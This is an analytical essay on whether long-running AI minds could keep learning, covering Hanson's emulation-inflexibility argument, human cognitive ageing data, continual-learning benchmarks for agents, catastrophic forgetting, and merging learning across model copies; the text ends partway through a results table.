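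A mind with more time could avoid choosing between learning more fields and having time to work in them. If it takes ten years to reach the frontier of a field, a person with a forty-year career can reach the frontier of two fields and have twenty years left to work in them, or reach the frontier of four and have no time left. A mind with 1,000 years could reach the frontier of ten fields in the first century and spend the remaining 900 years looking for connections between them. This is the best reason to expect breadth to lead to depth, provided that one mind finds such connections much better than a good team does.

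Speed would help with keeping up to date. Suppose that following new work in one field takes a tenth of a person's working time, so that nobody can follow more than ten fields. A mind at 100 times human speed would need only a thousandth of its time for each, because people outside would publish no faster than before. (If other fast copies were doing the publishing, it would lose this advantage.)

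People keep acquiring knowledge through middle age. Scientific American's *When Does Intelligence Peak?* describes how the psychologist Phillip Ackerman tested 288 educated adults aged 21 to 62 on subjects from art and law to electronics. The middle-aged generally knew more than the young, except in physics, chemistry and biology, where scores fell with age. Science scores were the most closely tied to abstract reasoning, which declines early, and this may explain the drop. Another possible reason is that the younger adults had studied science more recently.

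None of this shows that learning many fields makes the next one easier. Lemire remarks that although he speaks fluent French and English, he would need years of hard work to match a six-year-old's Chinese. A mind that had to start every field from nearly nothing could still acquire very broad knowledge, but its hundredth field would take the full ten years, just like its first.

### Hanson's claim that experience makes minds inflexible

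Hanson's *The Age of Em* contains the best-developed argument that a mind would not stay useful through a very long working life. He assumes that brain emulations don't physically decay as living brains do, but he expects them to become inflexible as they adapt to particular environments, as he says other complex adaptive systems do. Within "a subjective few centuries", he argues, an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire, probably to a much slower and cheaper speed.

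Robin Hanson's estimates of how long an emulation's useful career would last vary. In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he said perhaps a subjective century, and on the podcast Future Thinkers he said a century or two. His essay *More than death, fear decay* describes the few centuries in his book as a guess.

Hanson's *Why Does Software Rot?* bases its argument on a distinction between content and architecture. Content is whatever someone can add or change without disturbing the rest of a system, and architecture is everything else. Architecture gets harder to change as more content is built on it. A programmer who learns another library adds content. But a programmer who has spent 150 years designing software for a single processor, and must now design for a million processors at once, may have to rethink habits on which everything else depends, while a younger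 mind has fewer such habits to undo.

Hanson was answering a criticism by Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*. Lemire pointed to software that programmers have modified for decades without making it rigid. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers, and he considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original. Programmers manage this by dividing the code into modules, so someone fixing a sound problem, for instance, can look in a sound driver of a few thousand lines. Lemire thinks brains are also modular. He expects older AIs to be better than younger ones at most things, but with diminishing returns unless their environment changes.

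Hanson replied that systems like Linux grow old and large because their core architecture suits a stable problem. When the problem changes enough, people start again from scratch. He thinks this happens far too often to be explained by young programmers' preference for writing new code. Linux is also one of the projects that survived, and those that became unworkable are no longer around for comparison.

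Both positions allow that a mind could improve for a very long time if it kept adding content within an architecture that suited its work. They differ on how often the work would require a new architecture. Hanson's argument applies most directly to a mind that is supposed to master 100 fields or make discoveries that overturn its own earlier beliefs, so the prospects for such a mind are worse.

In *More than death, fear decay*, Hanson notes an exception: some generalist species have stayed adaptable over immense stretches of time, even though every individual animal ages. He thinks it likely that this required large evolutionary sacrifices and that no easy method exists. But if an expensive method exists, the owner of a very valuable mind might be willing to pay for it.

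Even if Hanson is right, a retired emulation may be no worse than a human. It retires because a younger emulation does the job better or more cheaply. A 300-year-old mind could know far more than any person and still lose its job to a 60-year-old mind.

### What ageing people can tell us

Human ageing seems at first to support Hanson. Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski combined published data on 16 psychological traits and abilities, including reasoning, memory span, knowledge, emotional stability and resistance to biased thinking. Gignac reports that overall functioning peaked between 55 and 60, began to decline around 65 and fell faster after 75. This is close to Hanson's estimate that emulations would peak at a subjective age of 50 or more.

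The age at which people peak depends partly on how the researchers weighted the traits. *When do humans reach their psychological peak?* (Petrova, 2026) describes two versions of their index. The first put 55 per cent of the weight on conventional intelligence tests and 45 per cent on core personality traits, and peaked near 60. The second gave those less weight so that it could include abilities such as financial literacy and moral reasoning, and peaked between 55 and 60. On the first version, 85-year-olds scored far below 18-year-olds, but on the second they scored about the same. Neither version measures how well people do a particular job.

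The components of the combined score change in opposite directions with age. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, declines from early adulthood, while crystallised intelligence, which consists of accumulated knowledge and vocabulary, keeps rising into people's sixties. Petrova reports that cognitive flexibility, measured by how well people work out and adapt to changing rules, also falls with age. Hanson's account predicts this, but losing neurons would presumably cause it too.

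Ramscar, Hendrix and colleagues suggest in *The myth of cognitive decline* that older people do worse on many tests because they have more memories to search. In their simulations, learning models reproduced the human pattern simply by acquiring knowledge. The paper concludes that the results reflect the predictable consequences of learning, "and not cognitive decline".

This is reassuring for humans but less so for an artificial mind, since one with 1,000 years of memories would have more to search than anyone alive. How much that would slow it down depends on how it searches. A computer can find an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 20 steps for a million items and 30 for a billion. A thousand times as much memory would then make a search only 50% longer. Lemire gives the example of Google, whose search engine does not slow down in proportion to the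 size of its index. It is unclear whether human memory searches anywhere near as efficiently.

*Recognition memory across the lifespan* describes Timothy Salthouse's well-known theory that mental operations slow down from people's twenties onwards, and that this general slowing is the main reason for later decline. A slow thinker may run out of time for the later steps of a task, or may lose the result of one step before the next is ready. If Salthouse is right, running an emulation on a processor with a constant speed would protect it from most of this decline.

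Some of the apparent slowing with age may occur outside the thinking itself. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* analysed 18 response-time tasks taken by people from young adulthood to early old age. Older participants were more cautious and took longer over steps outside the decision, particularly moving their hands, but processing speed did not decline linearly with age. For most of the intelligence measures, the time spent on those steps accounted for the whole link with age.

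On the other side, *Prediction in the Aging Brain* reviews evidence that older adults have trouble unlearning associations that no longer apply, and that this trouble is at least partly separate from slower processing. It is the closest this research comes to the inflexibility Hanson describes, but the associations were learned recently, so the tests don't show that decades of earlier learning caused the trouble.

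No amount of such data can settle the question, because a person's age and total experience increase together. Suppose a test score changes by *a* points a year through biological ageing and by *b* points a year through experience. Researchers can observe only the sum, *a* + *b*. If scores fall by one point a year after 65, ageing may be lowering them by three points while experience raises them by two. Or ageing may have no effect, and experience may be lowering them by one point. An emulation without biological ageing would improve by two points a year in the first case and get worse by one in the second.

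Comparing a novice and an expert of the same age isolates the effect of practice in one field, but it doesn't solve the problem, because both people have had 60 years of experience of some kind. Most of the data behind the combined index came from testing people of different ages at the same time, so the index may also reflect differences between generations.

Development and financial incentives are other possible causes. Edge's *A Separate Kind of Intelligence* describes biology as repeatedly turning flexible but inefficient systems into efficient but inflexible ones. If that change is part of growing up, it need not result from decay or the amount of experience, and an emulation of an adult might inherit a brain that had already gone through it. Lemire observes that someone with five years of Java experience has every incentive to ignore new programming languages. The emulation's owner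 could remove that incentive by ordering one copy to learn the new language while the others kept earning money.

If experience alone caused the decline that begins around 65 in humans, emulations should start to decline at about that subjective age, not after centuries, as Hanson estimates. His estimate makes sense only if biological decay causes much of the human decline, which leaves little human evidence for how much experience would contribute to decline in emulations. Hanson also considers variations on his scenario with older peak ages.

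In the comment thread *Can you think of exceptions?* on Hanson's blog, one commenter argued that decay explains all of the decline, since muscle and liver cells also decline even though their tasks never change. The same commenter thought artificial neural networks would not become harder to change as hand-written software does, because they still work after small changes. Another replied that networks still have some architecture and had not yet dealt with systems as complex as the ones at issue. Networks don't age biologically, but they can forget old skills and lose the ability to learn new ones, so researchers can run experiments on them that they can't run on brains.

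### Going back to a checkpoint

Unlike an ageing person, a software mind that has become too rigid can be restarted from a checkpoint saved when it was at its best. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save archive copies at least every five subjective minutes, so the owner would not have to recognise the peak at the time and could identify it later from the saved copies.

A copy restarted from a saved state knows nothing its predecessor learned after the save. Suppose a mind is at its best at 60 subjective years and worth running until 200. Restarting it ten times from its state at 60 gives 1,400 further subjective years of work, but no copy has more than 200 years of experience. Unless the owner can transfer the later lessons directly, each copy has to learn them from whatever the previous ones wrote down.

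Restarting replaces a single mind with a thousand years of experience with a line of shorter-lived minds that must teach each other. Each new copy starts as an expert, and its teacher was once the same mind, so the teacher knows exactly what the copy does not yet understand. But the burden of knowledge returns, because each copy has more to learn than the last. If a copy runs for 140 years and needs one year to absorb what a predecessor learned in ten, a copy with one predecessor would spend 14 years catching up, and a copy with ten would spend all 140. Dividing the material among specialists would postpone that point, and so would good textbooks, from which students can learn in a year what took others generations to work out.

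An owner could also keep checkpoints from several ages, using one from age 60 for work in a familiar field and one from age 30 for a field that demands new habits. Hanson expects something similar on a larger scale. The first people scanned would be at the peak of their careers, later scans would be of younger people who are better able to learn, and copies of these younger people would eventually replace the old emulations.

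### Workers that last a few hours

In Hanson's imagined economy, emulations assign most work to "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close. Many spur tasks take about one subjective hour. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but what they learn from the task is lost. Part of the saving presumably comes from needing less leisure and sleep. An ordinary emulation might work 12 hours of each subjective day, while a spur can spend nearly its whole existence working.

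The practice curve shows why an owner might accept that bargain. With an exponent of 0.3, one more day of practice makes a worker with ten years' experience about 0.008 per cent faster. If keeping a worker long enough to learn costs two or three times as much as using a spur, each day of learning costs an extra one or two days of spur labour. A worker whose lessons benefit nobody else would then need 33 to 67 years of further work to recover the extra cost of that one day.

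A lesson saves more time in total when other copies can use it. Suppose the owner keeps one long-lived worker and makes 10,000 spurs from its latest checkpoint every morning. The same saving of 0.008 per cent per spur adds up to about 0.8 of a working day every day, which recovers the time spent on the lesson in less than three days. So an owner who could not pool the lessons of many copies would have good reason to let one or a few copies learn and to use the rest as spurs. A language model that loses its lessons at the end of each session is already much like a spur.

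Spurs avoid the inflexibility Hanson describes. A mind saved at 55 could do a billion hours of work without aging, provided that the work did not change. But this does not help the mind accumulate learning, because it avoids aging by never learning anything from the work.

### No examples of a thousand-year-old thinker

An AI that learned to think by imitating people faces a different problem, because its training data covers people from childhood to old age but nobody who has been thinking for 1,000 years. Beyond a human lifespan, the AI has to extrapolate. There is no real person to check the result against, and it isn't clear what a correct imitation would be.

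A developer could train the AI to imitate how people learn instead of what they say at each age. If the AI captured the process by which a 40-year-old becomes a 41-year-old, it could in principle apply that process a thousand times. But small errors would accumulate. Suppose each simulated year preserves 99.9 per cent of the imitation's accuracy. After 40 years, 96 per cent would remain, but after 1,000 years only 37 per cent would.

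Brain emulations are less exposed to this, because they would reproduce the brain's mechanism and not just its behaviour. But scientists could compare how emulations and real brains change only over the length of a human lifetime. A slight error in how simulated connections strengthen might do no harm over 80 years but a great deal of harm over 800.

The objection has less force if the owner wants a competent AI rather than an accurate imitation of a 1,000-year-old person. An AI that also learned from results, such as whether its programs ran or its proofs were valid, could correct some of its errors without a human example to copy. In work where results are slow or hard to judge, it would get much less feedback, and the owner might do better to run many copies for the length of an ordinary career than one copy for a thousand years.

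## Can today's AI systems learn lastingly from their own work?

An AI gains little from running for a long time if it doesn't keep what it learns. Developers usually fix a language model's weights before they release it, so the model has to store anything it learns from its work outside the weights, unless someone retrains it.

### Where an agent can keep a lesson

Suppose an agent that answers questions about a shop's sales discovers on its first day that the database records electronics prices in cents but all other prices in dollars. One test in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses a database like this.

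The discovery is already in the agent's context, because the query and its result are part of the text. To produce each token, the network compares its current position with everything earlier in the text and draws on the parts that seem relevant, so the agent can use the lesson in its next query.

But context takes a lot of memory and fills up quickly. If each copy had a million tokens of context, Dean's imagined 2027 chip would have room for only eight copies, and at the human rate of thinking those million tokens would last just over four working days. After that, the system has to drop old text or summarise it, and summaries lose information. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a study by Zahn and Chana in which this kind of compression lost 60 per cent of the stored facts. Models can also get worse at using their context long before it is full, as *Memory-Centric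 Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out.

An agent with external memory writes notes, such as "electronics prices are in cents". Before answering a later question, it searches these notes, and the software copies the best matches into the context. The notes outlast the session, the owner can read and correct them, and the store can grow without a larger network. But the agent has to remember to search, the search has to find the right note, and the agent has to apply it correctly. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls it "functional forgetting" when a note still exists but ranks too low for the agent to find it. Notes can also go out of date. If the shop converts all its prices to dollars, the old note will make the agent's answers wrong until somebody changes it.

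Searching saved notes works less well when a task depends on many lessons at once. If each search has a 90 per cent chance of finding the right note, a system that needs five separate notes will find all of them only 59 per cent of the time. An experienced programmer draws on far more than five lessons in an afternoon, mostly without looking anything up.

To put the lesson into the weights, the owner has to train the network on examples of it. Training slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that makes the right answer more likely. Afterwards the model no longer needs the note or the search, and it may apply the lesson to cases the examples did not cover. However, training is expensive, and the owner can't easily find one lesson among billions of weights to correct or delete it. Copies with different weights also lose most of the savings from batching.

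*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is "loss of certification". After a release, people run benchmarks, safety reviews and integration tests on one version, and those results may not hold if the weights change. The paper proposes a way to keep training a model without changing the released file. This could spare users some technical trouble, but a model that has learned something will behave differently, so somebody would still have to test the new behaviour.

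### Catastrophic forgetting

The greatest danger of training on new material is that it can destroy old abilities. A network with only two weights is enough to show how. Let its output be

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

and start with both weights at zero. First we train it to answer 2 when both inputs are 1. The two weights contribute equally to the error, so training raises them together until both equal 1. Next we train it to answer 3 when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0. Only *w*₁ affects this answer, so training raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ alone. The new answer is right, but the network now gives 4 for the first problem instead of 2.

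The network could have solved both problems, with *w*₁ at 3 and *w*₂ at −1. But the second round of training measured only the error on the second problem, so it did not favour that solution over one that got the first wrong.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on sums that involved the number one, and then on sums that involved two. As it learned the second set, it quickly lost the ability to solve the first. People do not forget the ones when they learn the twos, so the result raised doubts about such networks as models of human memory.

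Researchers have developed three main families of remedies, which *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) summarises. The two-weight network shows what each would do:

- **Regularisation** penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. If we penalise any move away from 1 as heavily as an error on the new problem, *w*₁ settles at 2. The network then answers 2 instead of 3 on the new problem and 3 instead of 2 on the old one, so it has half learned the new lesson and half forgotten the old.
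- **Replay** mixes old examples with new ones. Training on both problems together leads to 3 and −1, and both answers are right. But somebody has to keep the old examples, and the more a mind has learned, the more it has to rehearse.
- **Added capacity** leaves the old weights alone and gives the new task weights of its own. A third weight of 2, switched on only for the second problem, solves both. The system must then know which problem it is facing, and at work nobody announces when one kind of task ends and another begins.

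A newer version of the third approach freezes the original network and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. This limits the damage because the owner can remove the adapter. But an adapter that keeps learning for years can forget what it learned earlier, for the same reason as the two-weight network.

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest training the main network only occasionally. The agent would collect its experience in a long-term memory. Between periods of work, it would replay the stored experience and train the network on what was most useful. They compare this to the human brain, where the hippocampus records events quickly and the cortex absorbs them slowly, partly during sleep. The plan is for future systems and is untested, and its results would depend on how well the agent chose what to replay.

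### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues measured this in a 2024 study in *Nature*. They trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two other kinds, and so on through thousands of pairs. The network did not need to remember earlier pairs, but its accuracy still fell from 89 per cent on an early pair to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler model without hidden layers.

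One cause is that units stop working. In many networks, each unit adds up its weighted inputs, and if the total is negative, it outputs zero. If training pushes a unit's weights so far that the total is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the result, so training stops adjusting them, and the network has one fewer unit for the next task. Weights also tend to grow during long training, so a step of the same size changes them proportionally less. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by a tenth, but a weight of 10 by only a thousandth.

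The study's remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly picks a few units that contribute little and gives them fresh random weights. The decline in learning resembles the inflexibility that Hanson predicts for brain emulations, yet this fairly simple remedy prevented it, at least in small networks. Nobody knows whether it would keep a large language model learning for subjective centuries.

Sutton is also more optimistic about forgetting. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The picture experiment doesn't test that claim, because it measured how well the network learned each new pair, not how well it remembered the old ones.

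### Agents with notes on the job

Most recent tests give the agent some kind of memory and leave the model's weights unchanged. Tablan and colleagues had agents play a bank employee who talks to simulated customers, looks up the rules in about 700 policy documents and changes the bank's records. An attempt succeeded if the records ended up exactly right. Each agent tried each of the 97 tasks four times, with a slightly different conversation each time.

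One version of the agent had no memory between attempts. A second found out after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and wrote itself a note about what had worked or what to avoid. After a failure, a third also received the correct sequence of actions once, and could turn it into a rule. The weights stayed the same in all three.

| Agent | Success per attempt | Solved in first round | Solved in fourth round | Solved again next time |
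|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 6 | no upward trend | – |
| Mistral Large, told only success or failure | 10.3% | 5 | 14 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, given corrections | 17.0% | 9 | 23 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 22 | no upward trend | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given corrections | 39.7% | 26 | 48 | 83% |

The last column shows how often an agent that had solved a task solved it again in the next round. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 70 per cent of the time without any memory and 83 per cent of the time with corrections. Mistral Large repeated its successes less often with corrections than without them, probably because corrections let it solve much harder tasks, on which it was more likely to fail the next time. Of 84 tasks that it never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections and five when it was told only the outcome.

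The first round matters more for the accumulation argument. Each agent tried all 97 tasks once before repeating any. Towards the end of that round, the agent with memory had notes from most of the other tasks, but over the whole round it did no better than the agent without memory. The notes helped when the same situation came back but did not noticeably help with a new one. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which most tasks depend on a rule specific to that task.

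There are other reasons for caution. The feedback was always correct, which is rare in real work, and each agent ran only once. The three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, though they have released their data and test software.

### Does experience help with the next task?

Asawa and colleagues designed their benchmark so that lessons from earlier tasks would help with later ones. It has six settings, from playing poker against an opponent with fixed weaknesses to forecasting furniture sales, each with 12 to 120 problems in sequence. They ran every system twice, once with its history and once with a fresh start on each problem. The difference between the two runs shows how much experience added to what the system could already do.

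They express the difference as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 per cent. The best result in the study was a gain of 25.4 per cent, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in context. The same model gained 18.2 per cent when it kept a notepad instead. A more elaborate system with an evolving "playbook" of lessons, run on GPT-5.4, gained 8.6 per cent and cost about twice as much to run as Sonnet 4.6 with plain context.

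Agents often failed because they held on to wrong conclusions. In the database test, agents answer 40 questions, and the table names and some formats change halfway through. Agents struggled to give up beliefs that this change had made false or that had been false from the start. In a medical setting, where agents estimate patients' survival from a series of clinical studies, even Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history learned almost nothing. Experts had confirmed that the studies contain learnable patterns, but the agents appeared to follow misleading ones.

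Some gains also disappeared when conditions changed. GPT-5.4 with plain context gained almost nothing on the first problem after each change, where only older lessons could help. Most of its improvement therefore came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

These results may be out of date, because in late November 2026 Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard listed only twelve systems, none with a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7. But a generally stronger model doesn't necessarily learn more from experience. Opus 4.7 gained 19.5 per cent with plain context, no more than the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

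In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the research skills of newer models. Five agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked through series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from one problem to the next, while the other started each problem afresh.

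A quarter of the way through, the agents that had kept their history led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the end their lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Experience had helped them find good solutions sooner but had done little to help them find better ones. In another experiment, relevant notes changed how the agents started and what they tried, but did not reliably improve the final result.

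For the accumulation argument, this is weak evidence that experience makes AI systems faster without making their results better. The 30-minute limit is short, each series had only three to five problems, and most comparisons rested on a single pair of runs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also averaged about 80 points without any history, so the problems may not have allowed much higher scores.

### Updating the weights after release

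None of these tests changed an agent's weights. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two approaches directly, using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They chose 109 tasks from four environments, such as one code repository or one database, so that the tasks in each environment had much in common. The agent made 16 parallel attempts at each task before learning from it, and only these attempts counted, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

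Without learning, the agent succeeded in 28.8 per cent of attempts. With records of earlier attempts in its context, it succeeded in 49.4 per cent. Updating its weights alone helped less than the records did, but combining the two gave the best result, 51.6 per cent.

The more successful method of updating weights, called GRPO, compares attempts at the same task. Suppose four of 16 attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. The method changes the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 fail and earn 0, they all match the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

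The second method uses the model as its own teacher. One version of the model is given a successful attempt, or feedback on a failed one, and the other learns to produce similar output without that information. When the researchers combined this method with context, results improved in some cases and worsened in others.

The agents' records suggest why combining context with GRPO worked. With earlier attempts in context, agents spent less time looking things up but often skipped checks that the new task required. GRPO training restored many of those checks while keeping most of the time savings. If larger models behave the same way, the two kinds of learning would partly complement each other, with context supplying facts about the environment and training improving how the agent uses them.

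The set-up gives weight updates an unusual advantage, because few jobs let a worker attempt the same task 16 times from the same starting point. *CLaaS* (2026), by Fallah and colleagues, describes a system that learns from single attempts instead. The system collects an agent's work during normal use and trains the weights in the background. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite a comparison by the same group in which weight updates did better than context at following instructions in an adversarial setting. The best approach evidently depends on the task.

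Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights itself, without ordinary training, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. But the model withdrew its edit in five of the eight reported sessions, and three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. Lasting learning would also require gains to build on each other, but each session started again from the original weights.

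### What METR's time horizon measures

AI systems can now do much longer tasks than they could a few years ago, which people may take as evidence that the systems learn as they work. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and said that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks.

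The 16 hours are the time a person would need, and the model may take much less or much more. The measure also doesn't compare the model's work late in a task with its work early on. A model could finish a 16-hour programming task using only the skills it had at the start, without getting better at programming.

During such a task, the model has to learn things and remember them. For example, it may discover in the first hour how a program handles errors and use that in the tenth. So a long time horizon shows that a model can use its context, and any notes it makes, to complete one fairly long piece of work. But its success on one task does not depend on having done the previous one. Longer horizons in newer models reflect better training by their developers and do not show whether any one copy improved through its own work. To test that, METR would have to give the same copy many long tasks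 in a row and compare it with copies that started fresh, much as Asawa and colleagues did with shorter tasks.

### Is anything missing?

Patel and Sutskever think today's systems lack human-like learning on the job. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed are building a company around the same view. They think the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's understanding will always be approximate and need constant updating. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, also sees continual learning as a possible obstacle. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel asked him for the most likely technical reason the world might not be full of superintelligences by 2036. Millidge imagined that AI might keep failing to generalise from its training and that continual learning might also prove too hard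 to solve, but he thought a lasting failure to generalise was unlikely.

By contrast, Tablan and colleagues argue that a model with fixed weights can learn continually if it has a good external memory and ordinary feedback from its work. They argue that retraining is expensive, risks making the model forget what it has learned, and requires another round of safety tests. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also argues that lasting learning does not strictly require changing the weights. It proposes letting the system improve how it manages its memory, so that it gets better at choosing what to store and when to look it up.

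Released products seem closer to this second approach. Meta's Muse Wonder, from October 2026, has an Active Memory feature that keeps a user's context between conversations, according to SC Media's *Meta releases new AI models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*. It also accepts a million tokens of context. Remembering a user's circumstances is useful, but it is much less than mastering the user's profession.

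Developers could fill some of the gap by retraining often. They could collect records of a model's work, train the next version on them and replace all the old copies. A model that gets new weights every six months might learn quickly enough for an employer who thinks at human speed. But for a copy that runs at ten times human speed, six months is five subjective years, and at 135 times it is more than 67 years. Until the next update, the copy would have to rely on its notes. Faster copies would need either more frequent training or much better memory than today's agents have.

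Part of the disagreement is about what counts as learning. A bank employee who handles a complaint correctly the second time has learned something, and external memory already lets agents do that. A trainee who becomes an expert over ten years has learned far more, including what to pay attention to and which problems resemble each other. Patel and Sutskever mean this second kind of learning, and no test described here lasted long enough to show whether external memory could produce it.

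Dorovatas and colleagues expect agents to need both context and changes to the weights. They point out that a memory outside the network must either grow without limit or discard details that may matter later, and that a frozen network cannot adapt if its work changes fundamentally. Today's comparisons may be too short to show the full extent of these problems. Plain context did better than dedicated memory systems in tests by Asawa and colleagues, and better than weight updates alone in tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues. But the agents in those tests worked through at most 120 problems in a row, and even a million tokens of context would last a full-time worker less than a week.

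## Can the separate learning of many copies be merged into one network?

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that thousands of identical digital agents can each study a different dataset and share what they learn in a way brains cannot, by averaging the changes to their weights. He says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. *Hinton*, a set of notes on one of his lectures, gives the example of 10,000 copies that each take a different course and then average their changes, after which every copy knows all 10,000 courses.

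Hinton thinks brains cannot merge their learning because what each brain learns depends on its particular hardware. A connection strength that suits one brain's neurons would be useless in another brain, whose neurons differ and connect differently. Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal" because the learned values work only on one piece of hardware. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him as saying that the computation "dies with the hardware". Digital weights are immortal in this sense, since any suitable machine can run them. A mortal computer can pass on its knowledge only by getting a younger one to imitate its outputs, which Hinton describes as slow and painful.

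How well averaging works depends largely on how long the copies learn separately first. Hinton's claim holds exactly if they average after every training step, but a single plain average taken after each copy has finished its course could lose nearly everything they learned.

### Averaging after every step

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient, which measures how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. The error on a set of examples is the average of the errors on each example, so its gradient is the average of the gradients for each example.

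Suppose N copies all have the weights *w*, and each works out a gradient on its own equal share of the data. If they average these gradients and take a step of size *η*, their new weights are

*w* − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / N.

One network that had processed all the data would have taken exactly the same step.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight, currently 1. The best weight is 4 for copy A's data and 0 for copy B's, and the error is half the squared distance from the best weight. The gradients are −3 for A and +1 for B, and their average is −1, so a step of size 0.1 raises the weight to 1.1. For the pooled data, the best weight is 2, so the gradient at the current weight is 1 − 2 = −1, and the same step also raises the weight to 1.1.

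This method, called data-parallel training, is the default for large language models, according to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). Hinton's comparison of chatbots with people therefore relies on a method that already works. But the copies act as one network that processes different parts of the data at once, rather than as separate learners. Together they learn only what a single network could have learned from the same data, though much faster.

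An owner could apply the same method to copies at work by recording what they do and training one network on all the records. Learning from every token would take roughly three times as much computing as the work itself. Mixing in older records would help prevent forgetting.

### How many copies can usefully learn at once

A batch is the data that all the copies process between two updates. Each copy's gradient combines a signal, the direction that would help on the data as a whole, with noise from the particular examples that copy happened to get. Averaging N gradients preserves the signal and divides the noise by √N, so larger batches speed up learning only until the noise is small compared with the signal.

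If the noise in one copy's gradient is ten times as large as the signal, averaging the gradients of 100 copies reduces the noise to the size of the signal, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to a tenth of the signal. Averaging a million would hardly improve the direction further. A much longer step wouldn't make up for this, because a gradient is accurate only close to the current weights.

When batches are small, doubling their size roughly halves the number of steps needed to train a network to a given error. Beyond a point researchers call the critical batch size, doubling reduces the number of steps much less. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) measures this point by training networks to the same error with different batch sizes and counting the steps.

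*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues had fitted to such measurements:

B* = 22.91 × *D*^0.47,

where *D* is the number of training tokens and B* is the critical batch size, also in tokens. For a billion training tokens, B* is about 390,000, and for 152 billion it is about 4.1 million. For the 30 trillion tokens of the earlier hardware example it would be about 49 million, although that is some 200 times more data than the largest run in that paper.

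At that batch size, the training run would need about 600,000 steps, one after another. If each took ten seconds, the run would last 70 days. Ten times as much data would allow a batch only three times as large, so the run would need 3.4 times as many steps and last about eight months. Adding more copies would shorten the run only a little and would require much more data and computing.

If the same limit applied to the company's 1,000 programmers, who each produce 100 tokens a second, they would fill a batch in about eight minutes. A million such programmers would fill one in half a second. A large network usually needs longer than that for a training step, so much of their experience would add little.

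The formula describes training on ordinary text, but work may provide a noisier signal. A copy that learns only whether a month-long project succeeded gets very little guidance from one result, so averaging over many more copies would help. There would still be a limit on how many copies can usefully learn at once, but it would be higher.

### Averaging less often

Exchanging gradients after every step requires very fast connections. Charles and colleagues tested a method called DiLoCo that needs far less communication. Each copy trains alone for a number of steps, usually 30, and then the copies average the changes in their weights. The method treats this average as one large gradient, adds momentum from earlier rounds, and gives every copy the resulting weights.

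The table below shows how much higher or lower the final error was than with averaging after every step. The total amount of text was the same in each comparison, so with eight copies, each read an eighth of it.

| Size of network | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million weights | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
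| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

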